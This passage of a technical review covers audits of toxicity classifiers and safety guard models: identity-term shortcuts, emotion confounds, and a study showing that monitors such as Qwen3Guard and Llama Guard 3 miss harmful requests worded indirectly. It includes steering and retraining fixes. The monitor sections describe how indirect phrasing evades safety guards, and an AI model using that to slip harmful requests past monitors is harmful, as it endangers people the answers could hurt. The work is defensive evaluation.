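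Nejadgholi and colleagues then tried to reach the same conclusion from activations, because a team may not have a labelled test set. They put several hundred words for anger and disgust into short sentences about seven protected groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and contrasted these sentences with random tweets. For 2,000 other tweets, they computed the TCAV score and the magnitude measure introduced earlier.

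The TCAV score was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, but this means little because directions computed from random tweets averaged 0.7. Their standard deviation was 0.4, close to what one would see if each direction scored either 0 or 1. This problem is expected when the activations come from just before the classification head. The magnitude was more informative. It was 0.15 for TweetEval, compared with 0.01 for random directions, 0.05 compared with 0.00 for Civil Comments, and 0.04 compared with 0.05 for Jigsaw.

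TweetEval stood out on both tests, and Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the magnitude can replace a labelled test set for comparing classifiers. Their second experiment only partly supports this conclusion. For each of four emotions, they wrote 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences about groups such as doctors, teachers and football players.

| Emotion | Civil Comments: false sufficiency | Magnitude | Jigsaw: false sufficiency | Magnitude | TweetEval: false sufficiency | Magnitude |
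|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

TweetEval has the highest false sufficiency and the highest magnitude for every emotion. But Civil Comments has a higher false sufficiency and a lower magnitude than Jigsaw for all four emotions, so magnitude ranks these two classifiers in the wrong order. On anger, the false sufficiency of Civil Comments was almost as high as TweetEval's, yet its magnitude was still lower than Jigsaw's.

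Two features of the method may contribute. The concept direction was a filter, which can misstate a classifier's sensitivity to a concept, and the magnitude depends on the scale of each classifier's activations and scores. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against using the magnitude as an absolute score or treating a low value as proof that a classifier has no flaw.

The labelled sentences are the stronger evidence. A platform that acted on these classifications would remove posts by people who object to hate speech or describe discrimination against their own group. With TweetEval, raising the threshold would not help, because a threshold high enough to leave up the objections would also leave up the hateful sentences. The platform would need a different classifier or human review of such posts. Error rates on real posts could be lower, since the test sentences follow simple templates.

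### Which kinds of toxicity drive the verdict

An auditor may also want to know how much a verdict depends on each kind of toxicity. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36,000 comments from the Civil Comments data. They then trained a second model, starting from the first one's weights, to recognise obscenity, threats, insults, sexual content and identity attacks. For each comment and subtype, they computed

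sensitivity = ∇f·∇g / ‖∇g‖²

where f is the classifier's output and g is the second model's output for the subtype. This is the rate at which f changes as g rises by one unit along its own gradient. Unlike TCAV, the method allows the concept to have a different direction in each comment.

Among toxic comments that the classifier flagged correctly, the average sensitivity was 0.091 for insults, 0.055 for sexual content, 0.046 for both obscenity and identity attacks, and 0.030 for threats. Garg and colleagues argue that the classifier relies too heavily on some subtypes, particularly insults. Label frequencies could produce the same pattern even if the classifier made no errors, since 49% of the training comments were labeled as insults and only 15% as threats. The readings for threats and identity attacks are also less trustworthy, because the second model found only about half of the comments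 of each kind.

The choice of method can reverse an explanation. For the 71 harmless comments that the classifier flagged, linear concept directions and the new method gave opposite signs for both obscenity and sexual content. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear assumption, but with only 71 comments and no error ranges, chance could also explain it. A moderator who used such readings to explain a wrongly flagged comment might give the commenter a different reason depending on the method.

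### Patterns that nobody listed in advance

Both of these studies started from concepts the researchers had chosen. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead used a language model to propose candidate concepts. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 CivilComments comments. GPT-4o then read 5,000 of the comments without their labels and suggested patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. They removed duplicates and faulty code from the 1,695 suggestions, kept the patterns that predicted toxicity in two separate parts of the data, and selected the ten with the best scores.

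A pattern can predict the label even if the classifier doesn't use that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite comments to remove each pattern. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked that the correct label had not changed. The table shows the average change in the classifier's toxicity probability, in percentage points.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
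|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues, such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
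| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the ten patterns contain words for the demographic groups that the dataset's creators had annotated. GPT-4o found them without access to those annotations, although it missed the categories "male" and "female". Word statistics alone did worse, because the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults.

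Each figure is an upper limit on its pattern's effect, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a comment together. For example, if a comment calls a gay politician an idiot and the rewrite lowers its toxicity probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the full 60-point drop counts towards both sexual orientation and derogatory terms. This may be why the seven patterns about groups and discrimination have such similar values. A stricter test on BERT removed one pattern at a time and confirmed nine of the ten patterns, all but interjections.

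The rewrites may also have made the comments milder. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their correct label, but a comment can become much less toxic and still count as toxic. The review covered only five comments per pattern, which is too few to judge the edits for any one pattern.

The figures also don't measure how often the classifiers flag harmless comments about gay people. The probability fell by an average of 49 points, so it must have averaged at least 49% before the edits, and the classifier must already have rated many of the comments as toxic. To measure false flags, a team would have to add identity terms to harmless comments and count how many verdicts change.

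### Shortcuts and legitimate evidence

A moderation policy offers a way to sort these patterns. If two comments differ only in the pattern, should the policy treat them differently?

Derogatory terms are often legitimate evidence that a comment is abusive. Calling another user an idiot is an insult, though a comment can also quote the insult or object to it. Mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation are not evidence on their own, because "I am gay" and "I am tall" should get the same verdict. An identity term matters only in combination with an attack, where it shows whom the attack targets. Treating words for racism and sexism as evidence of abuse is a particularly harmful shortcut because people need these words to report discrimination. Treating interjections as evidence is also a shortcut. Frequent use of "you" is weak evidence, since both insults and ordinary replies often address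 the reader.

The size of an effect doesn't show whether a pattern is legitimate evidence. The largest effect in the table is for derogatory terms, the pattern with the best claim to be legitimate.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same test to BERT classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews, where words like "superb" are legitimate evidence. They found no effect for any of the 13 patterns they could test, and take this as a sign that the test doesn't confuse legitimate evidence with shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rest of the review still conveyed it. When they used LEACE to erase the directions for eight of these patterns from a classifier's activations, its accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. A classifier can therefore use a concept even if a rewrite has no effect, because the text may contain other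 evidence for the same verdict.

The most successful repair for the toxicity classifiers was to retrain only the final layer on data in which every pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless comments. The benchmark divides comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities. In BERT, retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0 to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6 to 91.0%. In RoBERTa, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.7 to 72.1%. Earlier work that balanced the data with hand-made identity labels had reached 70.1%, so the automatic patterns worked about as well.

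Before the repair, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about two in five of them. An audit of false flags alone would not have found this error.

Another repair, which trained the classifier alongside a simple model of the shortcuts, reduced one kind of error but increased another. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the patterns from GPT-4o with three simpler lists. With the GPT-4o patterns, for all eight identities, accuracy was higher on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 percentage points, and lower on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Black and LGBTQ users would have seen the largest reduction in wrongly flagged comments, but the classifier would have missed more abuse for every group. A platform should therefore report both error rates for each group before it adopts such a repair.

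### Bluntness and the harm score

When a guard model protects a chat model, the harmful requests it misses matter most if the chat model would answer them. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested whether guards catch these requests. Karne used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version that differed only in how openly they stated the intent. Google's Gemma 4 answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

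The comparison depends on the versions asking for the same thing. Two people checked 100 of the requests and judged that the versions had the same intent in 97% and 100% of cases. They also picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of cases, but often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions. The contrast between indirect and blunt is therefore the most reliable.

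Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, and used the same threshold for all versions.

| Monitor | AUROC: indirect | AUROC: blunt | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 1.00 | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 1.00 | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 0.96 | 59% | 76% |
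| Linear probe on Gemma 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 43% | 94% |

AUROC stayed at 0.85 or above for every model except Llama Guard 3, even on indirect requests, but it did little to reveal how many requests the models missed at the chosen threshold. WildGuard, for example, had an AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests but missed 46% of them.

The monitors missed more of the indirect requests that Gemma 4 answered than of those it refused. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, caught 55% of the refused requests and 26% of the answered ones, while the linear probe caught 67% and 21%. Adding a second monitor helped little because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. When a flag from either monitor counted, no pair did better than the best single monitor at the same overall false positive rate.

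Fine-tuned encoders may have a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much each word in a text contributed to a RoBERTa classifier's predictions and found that explicit words largely determined them. The classifier was accurate overall but less so on indirect toxicity.

### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Karne computed a harm direction in Qwen3Guard by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless prompts from the average for 128 harmful ones, then measured each request's position along it in standard deviations of ordinary requests. Gemma 4 had refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. The softer versions were 2.1 standard deviations lower along the harm direction. The intent was the same, so a probe built on this direction measures wording as well as harm.

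Karne then steered Qwen3Guard along a bluntness direction, calculated from half of the requests as the average activation for blunt versions minus the average for indirect ones. Karne tested the steering on indirect requests from the other half that Gemma 4 had answered, leaving their text unchanged. A step of 1 is the average distance between the two versions. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

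| Step | Bluntness direction | Same, without its harm component | Bluntness direction from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Karne computed the most revealing direction from 450 ordinary, harmless requests in the same three kinds of wording, so it contains no contrast between harm and harmlessness. At half a step, it had about two thirds of the original direction's effect, and at a full step, nearly all of it. Removing the harm component from the original direction left about half of its effect at half a step, so the guard's response to bluntness doesn't depend entirely on that harm direction.

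Half a step raised the harm reading by 2.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.1 that separated the real softer and blunt versions. The effect was this large because Karne added the direction at eight layers and at every token of the prompt, and the additions accumulate from layer to layer. The 91% in the table is therefore best compared with the 99% of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged after a complete change of wording.

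The bluntness direction may also encode length. The median indirect version had 46 tokens and the median blunt version had 32, and a direction computed from harmless text could reflect the same difference if those versions also varied in length. Recomputing the direction from versions of equal length would test this. Random directions are also a weak control. Karne did not ablate the bluntness direction, so other directions could account for part of the real wording's effect. The steering results come from one guard.

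The confound helps people who word harmful requests indirectly, which puts anyone the answers might hurt at risk. It does much less harm to users who word harmless requests plainly. Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of harmless requests in their original wording and 0.6% of the same requests when they were worded indirectly. This difference could grow if an operator chose a lower threshold.

### Training on matched wordings

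Karne also tried to repair Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning it on 450 of the harmful requests, then tested it on the other 197. After each run, Karne reset the threshold to restore the 1% false positive rate on ordinary requests. The first column of figures shows recall on the indirect test requests that Gemma 4 had answered. The other columns show the share of harmless requests flagged.

| Training data | Recall | Harmless, original wording | Harmless, indirect wording | Harmless, with alarming words |
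|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only the harmful requests in the training data came in all three wordings, the guard model apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings removed most of the resulting false positives and kept recall at 89%.

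The remaining problem is that the repaired guard flags more harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the original guard flagged about one and the repaired guard about 23. The last version in the table flagged 12. It added harmless requests with alarming words in all three wordings, and penalised the guard for moving its verdicts on harmless requests away from the original ones. In Llama Guard 3, the same two repairs raised the false positive rate on these prompts from 1.6% to 29.6% and 13.3%, respectively.

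Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to a guard's training data can lower its recall. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, and recall fell to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard probably learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. A training set that includes such prompts therefore also needs harmful examples in the same style.

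The experiment by Garg and colleagues may have failed for a related reason. They trained a classifier on 4,000 comments, then added 1,000 generated toxic sentences that avoided a list of toxic words, but no harmless sentences in the same style. On 200 comments from another source, the classifier then flagged 15 harmless comments, up from 9, and still missed 9 toxic ones. Its F1 score fell from 91.0% to 88.0%. The test was small, but its results don't support adding a new style to only one class.

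Karne's repair would work less well on new traffic than its 89% recall suggests, because the same process produced the wordings of the training and test requests. On 24 other collections of harmful text, the repair raised average recall from 44% to 55%. Karne did not try it on activation probes. A team could adapt it to them by building a contrast set with harmful and harmless requests in each wording, then using joint regression to estimate separate directions for harm and bluntness.

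### Named confounds and dominant directions

Researchers could test the effects of negative emotion, identity terms and bluntness because they could name these properties, write or find texts that differed in them, and compare the classifier's verdicts. If nobody can name a dominant direction in the activations, a team doesn't know which texts to write. It can move activations along the direction and see whether verdicts change, but it can't tell which users the change would affect.

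None of the three audits measured how much of the activations' variance lies along its confound, so they provide no evidence that unnamed dominant directions cause moderation errors, or that bluntness and identity terms correspond to dominant directions. Bluntness could change Qwen3Guard's verdicts through a direction with little variance if the guard's later layers are very sensitive to that direction.

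The evidence linking the two problems comes from other settings. Holstege and colleagues demonstrated the link in simulated data, where an irrelevant property agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and had five times the scale of the relevant one. Logistic regression relied heavily on the irrelevant property and did badly when the correlation disappeared. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, but it brought no significant improvement on their only text dataset, which did not concern moderation. The clusters of malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security* are closer to moderation and suggest that prompt style can follow leading principal components. That study did not test whether removing those components corrects the false flags.

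Rudman and colleagues found that the dominant direction in a fine-tuned classifier's activations can encode the label. If identity terms push comments towards "toxic" in such a classifier, they also indirectly move activations along that direction. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions for their word patterns, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. This suggests that such directions affect real toxicity verdicts, but their study did not report how much variance the directions accounted for.

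A team can test whether a dominant direction contributes to probe error in its own classifier by using pairs of texts that differ only in the suspected confound. It averages the difference in activations across the pairs, then measures the share of variance along that direction in ordinary traffic. Next, it fits one concept probe on raw activations and another on whitened activations, and compares how much the confound shifts each probe's score relative to how much the concept does. If the confound holds a large share of the variance and whitening reduces its influence without lowering the AUROC on a new source, the dominant direction probably caused at least part of the probe's error. If the share is small, whitening could increase the confound's influence, so balancing the contrast set is the better option.
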